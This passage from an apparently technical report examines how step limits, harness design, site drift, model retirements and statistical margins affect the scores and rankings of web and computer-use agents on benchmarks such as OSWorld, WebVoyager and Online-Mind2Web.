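| OSWorld | Agent S2 with GPT-4o | 21.1% (15) | 26.6% (50) |
| OSWorld-Verified | OpenCUA-7B (apparently) | 28.2% (50) | 26.7% (100) |
| WindowsAgentArena | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 54.1% (50) | 56.6% (100) |
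| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | about 14% (150) | about 14% (500) |

In *Agent S2*, raising the step limit from 15 to 50 added 5 to 9 percentage points to the success rate. With Claude 3.7, success on tasks that involve several applications roughly tripled, from 5.9% to 18.2%. The ranking of the three models didn't change, but Claude 3.7's lead over Claude 3.5 shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8.

Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps made much less difference. *OS-Symphony* reports a result that helps explain why. With GPT-5 and a 100-step limit on OSWorld, most attempts, successful or not, ended within 15 steps, so a limit of 50 would have stopped few of them.

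The 1.5-point drop for OpenCUA-7B seems to break the rule that S(B) can't fall, but it is weak evidence that the longer budget did any harm. Each figure is the average of three runs, and the two budgets were tested in separate runs. In *OpenCUA*, repeated 100-step runs of another model ranged from 43.9% to 46.1%. The name OpenCUA-7B is inferred from that model's matching 50-step score in *Agentic Lybic* (2025).

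GPT-5.5's flat result on OSWorld 2.0 has a similar explanation to the small gains on OSWorld. The model averaged 95 steps per task with a limit of 500, so even a limit of 150 probably stopped few attempts. (Its main 500-step result was 13.0%, slightly below the rounded figure in the table.) A higher limit helps on long tasks only if the agent keeps working and does something useful with the extra steps.

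Most leading results on OSWorld-Verified now use a limit of 100 steps. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports 93.5% with that limit, and the seven other leaderboard entries in its comparison also had 100 steps. The shared limit removes one difference between these results, as long as a step means the same thing in each harness.

### Which agents could a tighter limit hurt most?

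Awadallah and colleagues gave every agent up to 100 steps and reported the average number of actions each one took per task, counting both successes and failures.

| Agent | Actions per WebVoyager task | Cost per WebVoyager task | Actions per WebTailBench task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fara-7B | 16.5 | $0.025 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 with set-of-marks | 16.6 | $0.316 | 29.8 |
| o3 with set-of-marks | 28.3 | $0.514 | 41.1 |
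| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 38.0 | $0.913 | 58.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3 | $0.082 | 41.1 |

On WebVoyager, a 30-step limit could hurt computer-use-preview and UI-TARS most. The averages even give a minimum for the share of attempts it would stop. If no attempt has more than 100 actions and a share p has more than 30, the average can't exceed 30(1 − p) + 100p, so

p ≥ (average − 30) / 70

At least 11% of computer-use-preview's attempts and 16% of UI-TARS's must have taken more than 30 actions. Fara-7B's average is below 30, so the formula gives no minimum for it. On WebTailBench, the minimum is 41% for computer-use-preview and 16% for Fara-7B, which took as many actions there as UI-TARS. An agent that seems unaffected by a tight limit on one benchmark may be affected on another.

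The assumption that attempts had at most 100 actions may be wrong. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open model in the same study, averaged 42.3 actions on WebVoyager with a spread of 60.5. If the spread is a standard deviation, some attempts must have had more than 100 actions, because numbers between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 49. Perhaps one step could hold several actions, or the count included retries.

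A step limit lowers the success rate only when it stops an attempt that would have succeeded, and long attempts fail more often. Xue and colleagues found that failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones for Browser Use, Claude 3.7 and Operator, mainly because the agents repeated actions or ran into pop-ups. Computer-use-preview failed 29.1% of the WebVoyager tasks. In the extreme case where all those failed attempts ran for 100 actions, the successful ones would have averaged only about 13, and a 30-step limit might have barely lowered the score. An agent's average step count can therefore suggest that a limit may affect it, but measuring the loss requires data on individual attempts.

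Operator is also at risk from a step limit because it explored each site widely before committing to a route. On the tasks it solved, it took 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotators, while most other agents took about as many as people. At that ratio, a task that takes a person 11 steps would take Operator 29, more than the 25 that three other agents were allowed.

A tighter limit also changes which tasks an agent can pass. In the successful attempts that Awadallah and colleagues collected as training data, buying one item took an average of 10 actions, a flight search 21, a hotel booking 28, and a shopping list of three to seven items 51. With 30 steps, an agent could buy one item but would rarely finish a shopping list, so the benchmark would mostly measure performance on short tasks, even if it included long ones.

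Different step limits may also explain part of the disagreement over OpenAI's model. In three WebVoyager tests, its score fell as the limit did, from 87% with 200 steps to 61% with 75. But on Online-Mind2Web it did slightly better with 50 steps than with 100, so the step limit can't be the whole explanation.

### Why 100 steps may not equal 100 steps

Most harnesses count each turn as one step, however many actions it contains. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 returned an average of 2.03 actions per step, and once returned 24, while Claude Opus 4.6 always returned one. A limit of 100 steps therefore allowed GPT-5.4 about 200 actions and Opus 100.

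| Test | Agent | Steps per task | Actions or tool calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odysseys | GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | about 131 |
| Odysseys | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 95.2 | 149.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, several calls per step | 103 | 481.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 190.5 | 190.5 |

GPT-5.4 takes fewer steps than Opus but more actions. The last two rows show Claude Opus 4.8 under two rules. When it could make several calls per step, it took about half as many steps but made two and a half times as many calls, and its score rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop software tasks, also warns that GPT-5.4 averages only 19 steps partly because it packs several operations into one step.

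Batching several actions into one step saves steps when a live site behaves as expected. But an agent that types a query, presses Enter and clicks a result in one step has to guess where the result will appear, and a cookie banner can make that guess wrong.

#### Action lists

What counts as one step also differs between harnesses. To search a site, the MolmoWeb agent clicks the search box, types the query and presses Enter, which takes three steps. In *WebGym*, one "type" action does all three. Ten searches would use 30 steps in MolmoWeb's harness and 10 in WebGym's.

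A command that opens any web address saves even more steps. The agent in an early version of *WebFovea* used such a command 692 times across 70 tasks, sometimes to query a site's data service directly. It got 58% of its correct answers through such shortcuts. The developers later removed the command, which presumably made each answer take more steps.

Scrolling and waiting also use up steps. Gupta and colleagues list a "wait" action for pages that are slow to load. Across the models in *OSWorld 2.0*, waiting made up 13.9% of all actions, even though the harness already paused for three seconds after each one. Site drift can therefore make a fixed step limit tighter. If a shop's pages load more slowly than last year, or a new banner needs a click, the agent has fewer of its 100 steps left for the task.

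#### Delegation

Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are copies of a model with their own instructions and turns. *StateAct* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 this way on OSWorld 2.0. The main agent could take up to 200 turns per task and used about 57, while its sub-agents used about 98 more, for a total of about 155. The same model used 103 steps in the benchmark's own harness. The setup with sub-agents therefore needed about 50% more steps, but would appear to need about half as many if only the main agent's turns were counted.

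The developers use the full count of 155 when they compare their agent with others. But the limit covers only the main agent. Each sub-agent can take up to 50 more turns, so an attempt that calls four sub-agents could reach 400 turns without breaking a 200-turn limit.

These differences also affect comparisons between harnesses. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reports that its agent scored 10.1 points higher than Anthropic's own, with both using Claude Opus 5 and a 100-step budget. The paper reasonably attributes the gap to the harness. But a harness can raise a score by planning better or by fitting more work into each step, and using the same step limit doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

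### Limits on steps, tokens, money and time

Testers can limit something other than steps. Each alternative makes agents equal in one respect and leaves other differences in place.

| Limit on | What it makes equal | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | Turns with the website | A step can contain more or less work |
| Tokens | The amount a model reads or writes | Models split text and images into tokens differently |
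| Money | The tester's spending | Prices change, so others can't repeat the test exactly |
| Time | The user's wait | Slow websites and busy servers count against the agent |

Agents that take a similar number of steps can differ widely in cost. UI-TARS and computer-use-preview took a similar number of actions on WebVoyager, but computer-use-preview cost 11 times as much per task. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged around 100 steps when they could batch actions. Opus wrote about 224,000 tokens per task at a cost of roughly $72, while GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 at a cost of roughly $26.

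Cost also depends on the harness. *StateAct* reports a cost of about $7.80 per task with Claude Opus 4.8, roughly a ninth of the benchmark's figure for the same model, and a higher success rate (26.9% versus 20.6%). A spending limit would therefore favor an efficient harness as well as a capable model.

Token use can also grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose a harness resends every earlier screenshot at each step. The model processes one screenshot at step 1, two at step 2 and so on, for a total of B(B + 1)/2 over B steps. The total is 465 screenshots for 30 steps and 5,050 for 100, almost eleven times as many. A token limit would stop such an agent much earlier than one that receives only the latest few screenshots, even if both needed the same number of clicks.

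Time limits reflect the delay users notice, but they are the hardest limits to reproduce on live sites. An agent could lose points only because a website or model provider was slow during the test. In the Odysseys tests, 100 steps with Claude Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50. At that speed, a ten-minute limit would allow only about 33 steps.

In *WebSight* (2025), the agent had ten minutes per task, and 15 of its 16 failures were timeouts. It gave 35 answers, and 34 were right. These counts imply 50 tasks and a success rate of 68%, but with unlimited time the rate could have been anywhere from 68% to 98%. We can't assume the agent would have been as accurate on the unfinished tasks, because they may have been harder.

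Many tests have more than one limit, and the one in the paper's summary may not be the one that stops the agent. *WebFovea* limits both steps and time. It reports that attempts often ran out of time first, so raising only one of the limits had little effect. In such a test, few attempts may be able to use all of a stated 100 steps.

### Getting a 30-step score from a 100-step log

Testers who save each attempt can often calculate its result under a smaller limit without running the agent again. They count an attempt as a success only if the judge passed it and the agent stopped within the smaller limit. Here is an invented log of five attempts with a 100-step budget:

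| Attempt | Last step | Verdict | Counts within 100 | Counts within 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 27 | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 44 | Pass | Yes | No |
| 4 | 18 | Fail | No | No |
| 5 | 100, still running | Fail | No | No |

The success rate is 60% with a limit of 100 steps and 40% with a limit of 30. Both figures come from the same attempts on the same pages, so site drift and luck can't affect the difference between them, as they could in two separate runs. The judge doesn't need to regrade anything, because any attempt that ended by step 30 is the same under both limits. Testers can repeat the calculation for every limit from 1 to 100 to draw the whole curve S(B) and see where the ranking of two agents changes.

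Cutting a longer run at step 30 shows how the agent would have done under a 30-step limit only if its first 30 steps would have been the same. This method fails if the prompt mentioned the step limit, if a planner divided the available steps between parts of the task, or if the harness would have forced an answer at step 30. In the last case, testers could ask the model to answer based on its first 30 steps, but that is a new test and the answer needs its own verdict. A new verdict is also needed if the judge gives credit for unfinished attempts, because it has to grade the shortened record.

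The log must also use the same units as the step limit. If it records only turns, testers can't use it to apply a limit of 30 actions to an agent that takes several actions per turn. If an agent has sub-agents, testers need to decide whose turns count toward the limit and log all of those turns.

Retries can also inflate the success rate estimated for a shorter step limit. Suppose the connection drops at step 60, the harness starts again, and the new attempt succeeds in 20 steps. If the log keeps only the final attempt, the task counts as a success within 30 steps. Under a real 30-step limit, the original attempt would have failed at step 30, before the connection dropped, and there would have been no retry. Testers therefore need to keep the abandoned attempts as well.

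A short log can't be extended in the same way. With a 30-step limit, attempts 3 and 5 would both have been cut off, and the log wouldn't show that one of them was about to succeed. We could conclude only that the success rate with more steps is between 40% and 80%.

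## Does testing every agent in the same window make scores comparable?

Testers have to run all agents in the same evaluation window to stop site drift from favouring one of them. They can use a saved log to apply a shorter step limit afterwards, but they can't rerun an agent on the websites as they were last year. Readers can compare scores from the same window with each other, but not directly with scores from an earlier one. To link two windows, testers can run an unchanged reference agent in both. This works only if the changes in the test affected the reference agent about as much as they affected the agents tested only in the earlier window.

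### What a shared window controls

If two agents search for a hotel in Bali in the same week, both usually see the same version of the booking site, with the same calendar and cookie banner and mostly the same rooms. Any expired tasks are the same for both agents.

Some conditions can still differ within the window. A hotel may sell its last room between one attempt and the next, and the time of day, the tester's location and A/B tests can all change what an agent sees. If all the requests come from one IP address, the agent tested last may also meet more bot checks.

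Some kinds of content change much faster than others. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replayed 246 recorded attempts on live servers that give agents access to outside tools and data. Only 33% of the recorded results were identical on replay, with 90% matching for developer tools but 19 to 25% for scholarly and government sources that rank search results. The study tested these servers rather than websites that an agent clicks through, and a changed result doesn't necessarily make a task harder. Still, when a test is run probably matters more for tasks that depend on search results than for tasks that use technical documentation.

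The date of judging can also affect a score. The judge in *EverydayBench* reopens the web pages that an agent cited and checks whether they support its claims. When it graded the same finished work again, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. Even if two agents run on the same day, one could therefore score about six points lower because its work was graded three weeks later. WebJudge avoids this problem because it uses saved screenshots.

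New attempts gave steadier results. Three agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did the EverydayBench tasks twice, 30 days apart, and the judge graded each round promptly. Their scores showed no systematic decline and their ranking stayed the same. The order also stayed the same in 299 of 342 comparisons (87.4%) between agents on individual tasks. A month's delay mattered little for these agents, whose average scores were well apart. It might matter more for computer-use agents, since a redesign can move the buttons they need to click.

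### Which scores in the RMSWeb table belong together?

Liu and colleagues tested all their own models in the same window because scores can drift as websites change. They took two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, and tested each before training, after training on successful attempts, and after further reinforcement learning. They ran all six versions with the same harness, tasks and judges.

The paper's evaluation window can't have been very short. Six models made three attempts at each of 1,497 tasks, or 26,946 attempts in total. If each attempt took five minutes on average, running sixteen at a time would have taken almost six days without a break. The paper doesn't give the dates or the order of the runs. If the team finished one model before starting the next, the last model may have faced slightly different versions of the websites from the first.

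The main table also lists twelve agents from six other papers, with a warning that their test conditions differ. These examples show which comparisons are sound:

| Comparison | Benchmark | Scores | What the tests share | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSWeb 8B before and after reinforcement learning | WebVoyager | 82.7% and 86.4% | Window, tasks, harness and judge | Yes |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Fara-7B | WebVoyager | 66.4% and 73.5% | Tasks, step limit, retry rules and judge | Mostly |
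| Fara-7B and RMSWeb 8B | WebVoyager | 73.5% and 86.4% | Most tasks, and GPT-4o as the judge | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and RMSWeb 32B | Online-Mind2Web | 67.7% and 68.1% | Most tasks | No |

The comparison between UI-TARS and Fara-7B is mostly sound because Awadallah and colleagues tested both under the same rules. But they give test dates only for OpenAI's models, so UI-TARS and Fara-7B may have run some weeks apart.

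The near-tie with Claude Sonnet 4 is much weaker evidence, because Claude's score covers 291 of the 300 tasks and comes from another team's test. The near-tie doesn't show that the 32B model is as good as Claude, and a rerun under matched conditions could put either one clearly ahead.

Even scores that the table credits to one paper may come from different tests. The table credits three Gemini scores to Gupta and colleagues, but only two of them are averages of several runs. The third, 57.3% on Online-Mind2Web, matches the WebJudge score that Yutori published for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Gupta and colleagues may have taken it from Yutori rather than running the test themselves.

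Liu and colleagues also use the outside scores to argue that their 8B model offers one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost. They acknowledge that the test conditions differ, but readers can't tell how much this affects the result, because no model has both an outside score and a score from their own tests. Fara-7B's weights are public, so they could have run it alongside their own six models. Comparing its old and new scores would have shown how much the change of date, harness and judging method mattered for at least one agent.

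### Linking two windows with a reference agent

Suppose a team wants to compare a new agent with an old one that it can no longer run. If it tested the same reference agent in both windows, it can calculate

corrected difference = (new now − reference now) − (old then − reference then)

Here is an invented example:

| Agent | Earlier window | Current window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent | 60% | – |
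| New agent | – | 66% |
| Reference agent | 40% | 48% |

The new agent scored 6 points higher than the old one, but the reference agent gained 8 points without changing, which suggests that the test became easier. The old agent led the reference by 20 points and the new agent leads it by 18, so the old agent would probably score about 68% today, 2 points more than the new one.

The result depends on an assumption about how the old agent would have changed. If somebody could run it today, the corrected difference would equal

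(new now − old now) + (change in old − change in reference)

where "change" means an agent's current score minus its earlier score. The first bracket is the comparison we want, and the second is the error. The error is zero only if the changes in the test moved the old agent and the reference by the same amount. If the old agent would have gained only 3 points, it would score 63% today and the new agent would be 3 points ahead, not 2 behind. The new agent's sensitivity to drift doesn't matter, because it has taken only the current test.

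The correction also adds the random error of two more scores, so it is less precise than a direct comparison. If the old agent still works, rerunning it is better.

A change in the judge can also move the reference agent's score. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to measure this separately. Testers have the current judge regrade a fixed set of items with human verdicts at regular intervals. Because the items never change, any lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge. On a live benchmark, these items could be saved trajectories. If the reference agent gained 8 points but the judge's pass rate on the saved trajectories also rose by 5 percentage points, only about 3 points of the gain could be attributed to changes in the websites.

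### When drift moves agents by different amounts

Adding the same number of points to every score can't work near 0% or 100%. If the old agent in the example had scored 95%, the correction would predict a current score of 103%.

One alternative is to work with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The reference agent's odds rose from 40:60 to 48:52, an increase of about 38%. The same increase in odds would take an agent from 95% to 96.3%, and the old agent from 60% to 67.5%, almost the same as the 68% from simple addition. The choice of method matters little in the middle of the scale but a lot near the ends.

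Expired tasks need a different calculation because they remove a share of each agent's successes. Suppose the old agent scored 80% and the reference 30%, and 12% of the tasks then expired. If those tasks were of average difficulty for both agents, the old agent would fall to 70.4% and the reference to 26.4%. Here is what each method would predict for the old agent:

| Method | Predicted score | Error |
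| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the reference agent's loss in points | 76.4% | 6.0 points too high |
| Apply the reference agent's change in odds | 77.0% | 6.6 points too high |
| Apply the reference agent's percentage loss | 70.4% | None |

With the first method, a new agent exactly as good as the old one would look six points worse. Testers therefore need some idea of why the reference agent's score changed before they choose a correction.

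Redesigns are harder to correct for because they can help one agent much more than another, as they did in the tests on copied websites. If a redesign helps the reference agent more than it would help the old agent, the correction overestimates what the old agent would score now.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) removed a faulty check from a benchmark that does not use the live web and rescored the same 4,320 attempts. The overall pass rate dropped from 94.3% to 65.5%, but individual agents lost anywhere from 24.0 to 33.6 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 0.28 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus to almost nine points behind. A correction based on one agent's drop could therefore have been wrong by up to 9.6 points for another.

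Several reference agents would let testers check whether drift affects agents roughly equally. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) sets out a similar check for people's votes on model answers. For each unchanged model, it estimates the drift from comparisons that don't involve that model, subtracts the drift from the model's own results, and checks whether a trend remains. Suppose reference agents A, B and C gained 8, 7 and 1 points on a live benchmark. The average gain of A and B would overestimate C's gain by 6.5 points, which would be a good reason not to apply one correction to every agent.

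### Reference models that change or disappear

Companies have already withdrawn many of the hosted models used in published live-web tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, except GPT-4o's, which OpenAI announced in October 2026.

| Model | Use in published tests | Shutdown date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agent in *An Illusion of Progress?* | 28 October 2025 |
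| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agent in *An Illusion of Progress?* | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside result in the RMSWeb table | 15 June 2026 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | Baseline in the Fara-7B report | 23 July 2026 |
| o4-mini | WebJudge's model in several studies | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Baselines in the Fara-7B report | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Common WebVoyager judge, and the model in three agents in *An Illusion of Progress?* | 14 January 2027 |

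After GPT-4o shuts down, outside testers will have no standard OpenAI or Anthropic API for the models behind any of the six agents in *An Illusion of Progress?*. Its scores will remain useful as a record of early 2025, but it will be hard to measure how those agents would do on today's websites. (Some models may stay available for longer on other companies' cloud platforms.)

The loss of o4-mini and GPT-4o also affects judging, because researchers can no longer have the original judge grade both old and new attempts. Researchers can measure the effect of switching judges if both grade some of the same attempts before the old one becomes unavailable. Similarly, a team can replace a reference agent by running the old and new ones side by side in one final window, then using only the new one.

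Model retirements may leave little time for such a test. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and acknowledges that retirements take models away from researchers doing comparative studies. It has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again. OpenAI may give only about two weeks' notice for preview models, which it says include computer-use-preview.

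A model that changes under the same name can cause more trouble than one that disappears, because the tester gets no error message. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been on general release for only eight weeks. A team that used Gemini 3.7 Flash as a reference in September and ran it again in November would have tested Gemini 3.8 Flash without knowing it. If the reference agent's 8-point gain in the earlier example came entirely from such an upgrade, changes to the websites would have contributed nothing to it, and the new agent's 6-point lead would be real.

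Papers often don't identify their models precisely enough for readers to notice such changes. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) surveyed research papers and found that only 14% of references to major companies' models named an exact version. About a third of the papers that used closed models already depended on one that its provider had shut down. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that 41.6% of model mentions in biomedical papers referred to a model with a retirement date within two years of publication. The rates may differ for live-web studies, but the table above suggests that they have the same problem.

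An open model is a safer reference if the team saves its weights and runs it on its own computers, because a provider can retire a hosted copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider had retired Gemma 3 12B, one of the study's main baselines, by the time the researchers tried to query the models again. The paper recommends saving every raw output and dating each measurement and ranking.

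However, open models that are cheap to run are usually small. Fara-7B, for example, scores well below the best agents on Online-Mind2Web, so a site redesign that stops it might hardly affect a stronger model. A larger open model would be a closer match to the best agents but would cost more to run in every window.

### How long does a score stay informative?

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) estimated how quickly test results go out of date for the recruitment firm micro1's AI agent, which conducts video job interviews. The study did not use a live-web benchmark. Reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches from March to August 2026.

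The researchers modelled the agent's reliability as a random walk, which means that each week it moves up or down by an unpredictable amount. Let P be the variance of the estimate at the last test and q the variance of one week's movement. After h weeks without a test, the variance of the estimate is

P + qh

The typical error is the square root of this number. It grows more slowly than time because some upward and downward movements cancel out.

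Zhang and Esposito measured reliability in standard deviations of the interview scores. When they allowed for the firm's three recorded updates, a typical week's movement was 0.086, so q was about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply that P was about 0.003. The typical error was therefore 0.18 after four weeks, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve.

They then asked when this error would reach 0.20, the largest change they had seen around an update. The answer is

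(0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

After about five weeks without a test, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. This estimate is very uncertain (the range is 1 to 21 weeks) because 14 batches provide little information about q.

A random walk may also be the wrong model for this agent. Most of the movement came in a few jumps, including one in late May that matched no recorded update. When the researchers also allowed for that jump, the remaining data were consistent with no movement. An agent like this could stay the same for months or change the day after a test, so the firm can't safely ignore it for five weeks.

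The late-May jump may have come from an unrecorded change by the firm, an update to a hosted model under the same name, or a different mix of job candidates. Scores also shifted because a reviewer who joined in May scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague. This hid the agent's improvement, so the raw scores stayed almost flat while the adjusted scores rose by about 0.10 a month. The researchers could correct for this only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches.

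Testers could use the same method for WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, but the five-week figure doesn't apply to them. Suppose a live score has a standard error of 3 points and the benchmark typically moves by 1 point a week. The uncertainty would reach 5 points after (5² − 3²) / 1² = 16 weeks, or after only 4 weeks if the benchmark moved by 2 points a week. These numbers are invented, and to find the real ones, testers would have to run an unchanged agent regularly for several months.

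The random-walk model may fit a live benchmark with many websites better in one way, because jumps on individual sites would partly average out. But a random walk has no preferred direction, while expired tasks lower scores until somebody repairs or removes them. If testers don't update the task list, they would have to add a downward trend to the model, or it would overestimate what an old agent could score today.

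## How large must a difference be to count?

Two agents tested side by side in the same week can still score several percentage points apart by chance. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, a 6-point lead may be convincing if the testers compared the agents' results task by task, but inconclusive if a reader has only the two overall success rates.

### Where chance comes in

If testers repeated a whole evaluation, the score would change for several reasons. The benchmark might contain different but equally suitable tasks, such as finding a hotel in Lisbon instead of the one in Bali. The agent might click a different link on its second attempt. The website might load slowly or show a CAPTCHA in one run but not the other.

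Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts at the same task. Their variances add up:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within a task

On a live benchmark, the second term includes the agent's randomness and changes in how the websites behave from moment to moment. A tester who cares only about these 300 tasks can ignore the first term. Most readers also want to know how an agent would do on similar tasks, so they need both terms.

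Runs can differ even when testers set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, the same model attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature zero, and 113 (11.5%) passed once and failed once. The temperature can also affect how well an agent performs. Gupta and colleagues found that MolmoWeb solved 61.4% of WebVoyager tasks at temperature zero and 68.5% with their preferred setting, because at zero it more often got stuck repeating an action.

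### The margin between two scores

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent completes 60% of 300 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 54.5% to 65.5%.

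The difference between two independent scores is less certain than either score:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two agents that each score near 60% on 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 7.8 points. A smaller lead could be due to chance. Both margins and leads shrink as scores approach 100%. On WebVoyager, Project Mariner scored 90.5% and Operator scored 87%, a difference of 3.5 points. With about 600 tasks each, the margin is also about 3.5 points.

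### Comparing agents task by task

If both agents attempt the same tasks, testers can ignore the tasks that both solve or both fail and look only at the ones where the results differ. Let d be the share of tasks that exactly one agent solves, and D the difference between the two success rates. Then

paired SE = √((d − D²) / n)

If the agents disagree on 20% of 300 tasks and their scores are close, the standard error is about 2.6 points and the margin about 5.1. The margin is smaller because the agents find the same tasks easy or hard. If two agents each solved 60% of the tasks and their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of tasks, and the margin would again be 7.8 points.

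Here is an invented result for 300 tasks:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A succeeds | 150 | 39 |
| A fails | 21 | 90 |

Agent A scores 63% and agent B 57%. McNemar's test uses only the 60 tasks that one agent completed and the other failed. A completed 39 of these and B completed 21. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. That percentage is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 5%. A reader who had only the two success rates would have to use the wider margin of 7.8 points, which is larger than the 6-point gap, and couldn't rule out luck.

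Many papers publish only success rates, so nobody else can run the paired test.

*Back to Basics* tested agents on 536 WebVoyager tasks on live sites. Training the part of the agent that carries out each action raised its score from 59.9% to 65.5%. This 5.6-point gain is just under the unpaired margin of 5.8 points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.023. A 3.7-point difference between two other versions of the agent had a p-value of 0.13, so it could well be due to chance.

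Detecting a small improvement takes far more tasks than live benchmarks have. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points between two agents that disagree on 20% of tasks, testers would need about 1,740 tasks. WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench have 1,552 in total.

#### Comparing many agents

A leaderboard of ten agents contains 45 pairs. If all ten agents were equally good, about two pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that rankings of more than two models need both paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons.

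*Back to Basics* uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. A corrected value can't be lower than the one before it. The team tested the trained agent on four benchmarks, and correcting across them raised the WebVoyager p-value from 0.023 to 0.033, still below 0.05.

### What repeated runs do and don't fix

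Awadallah and colleagues also report the standard deviation between the three live runs behind each of their averages. The table shows it, in points, for five of their seven agents.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with set-of-marks | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| o3 with set-of-marks | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
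| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Fara-7B | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so differences in spread between agents don't mean much here. Still, o3's standard deviation of 6.5 on Online-Mind2Web is striking, because it should be no more than about 2.9 at o3's success rate if chance affected each task independently. Something such as a blocked site or a failing service may have affected many tasks in one run, although one extreme value in a table this size could also be a fluke. The paper also gives two WebVoyager averages for o3, 79.3% and 88.7%, so o3's row needs extra caution.

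Other live tests have been steadier. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use a person's browsing history, reports standard deviations of at most 1.4 points over three runs. It attributes the variation mainly to the live web because its agents ran at temperature zero. *WatchPoint*'s flipped tasks make that explanation doubtful, since models vary at temperature zero even without a live website.

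Coding benchmarks have the same problem without any website drift. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. A gap between two agents can vary even more. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 154 self-hosted tasks, the trained agent in *Back to Basics* led the untrained one by 10.4 points in the first run but by 5.6 on average over three.

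Averaging K runs reduces only the variation within tasks:

SE = √((variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n)

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, give enough data to see how much this helps. They ran agents three times on 187 shopping tasks from WebArena and reported the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time. Dividing the difference between these shares by three gives an estimate of the variance within tasks.

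| Model | Average score | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | SE, one run | SE, three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures. For Gemini, the variance between runs of the same task is (0.540 − 0.423) / 3, or about 0.039, which is 16% of the total variance of 0.25. The rest comes from some tasks being harder than others, and repeating the same tasks can't reduce it. Treating three runs of 300 tasks as 900 separate tasks would therefore give too small a standard error, 1.6 points at a 60% success rate.

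Averaging helps more in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half:

| Method | Difference needed for significance |
| --- | --- |
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 2–4 points |

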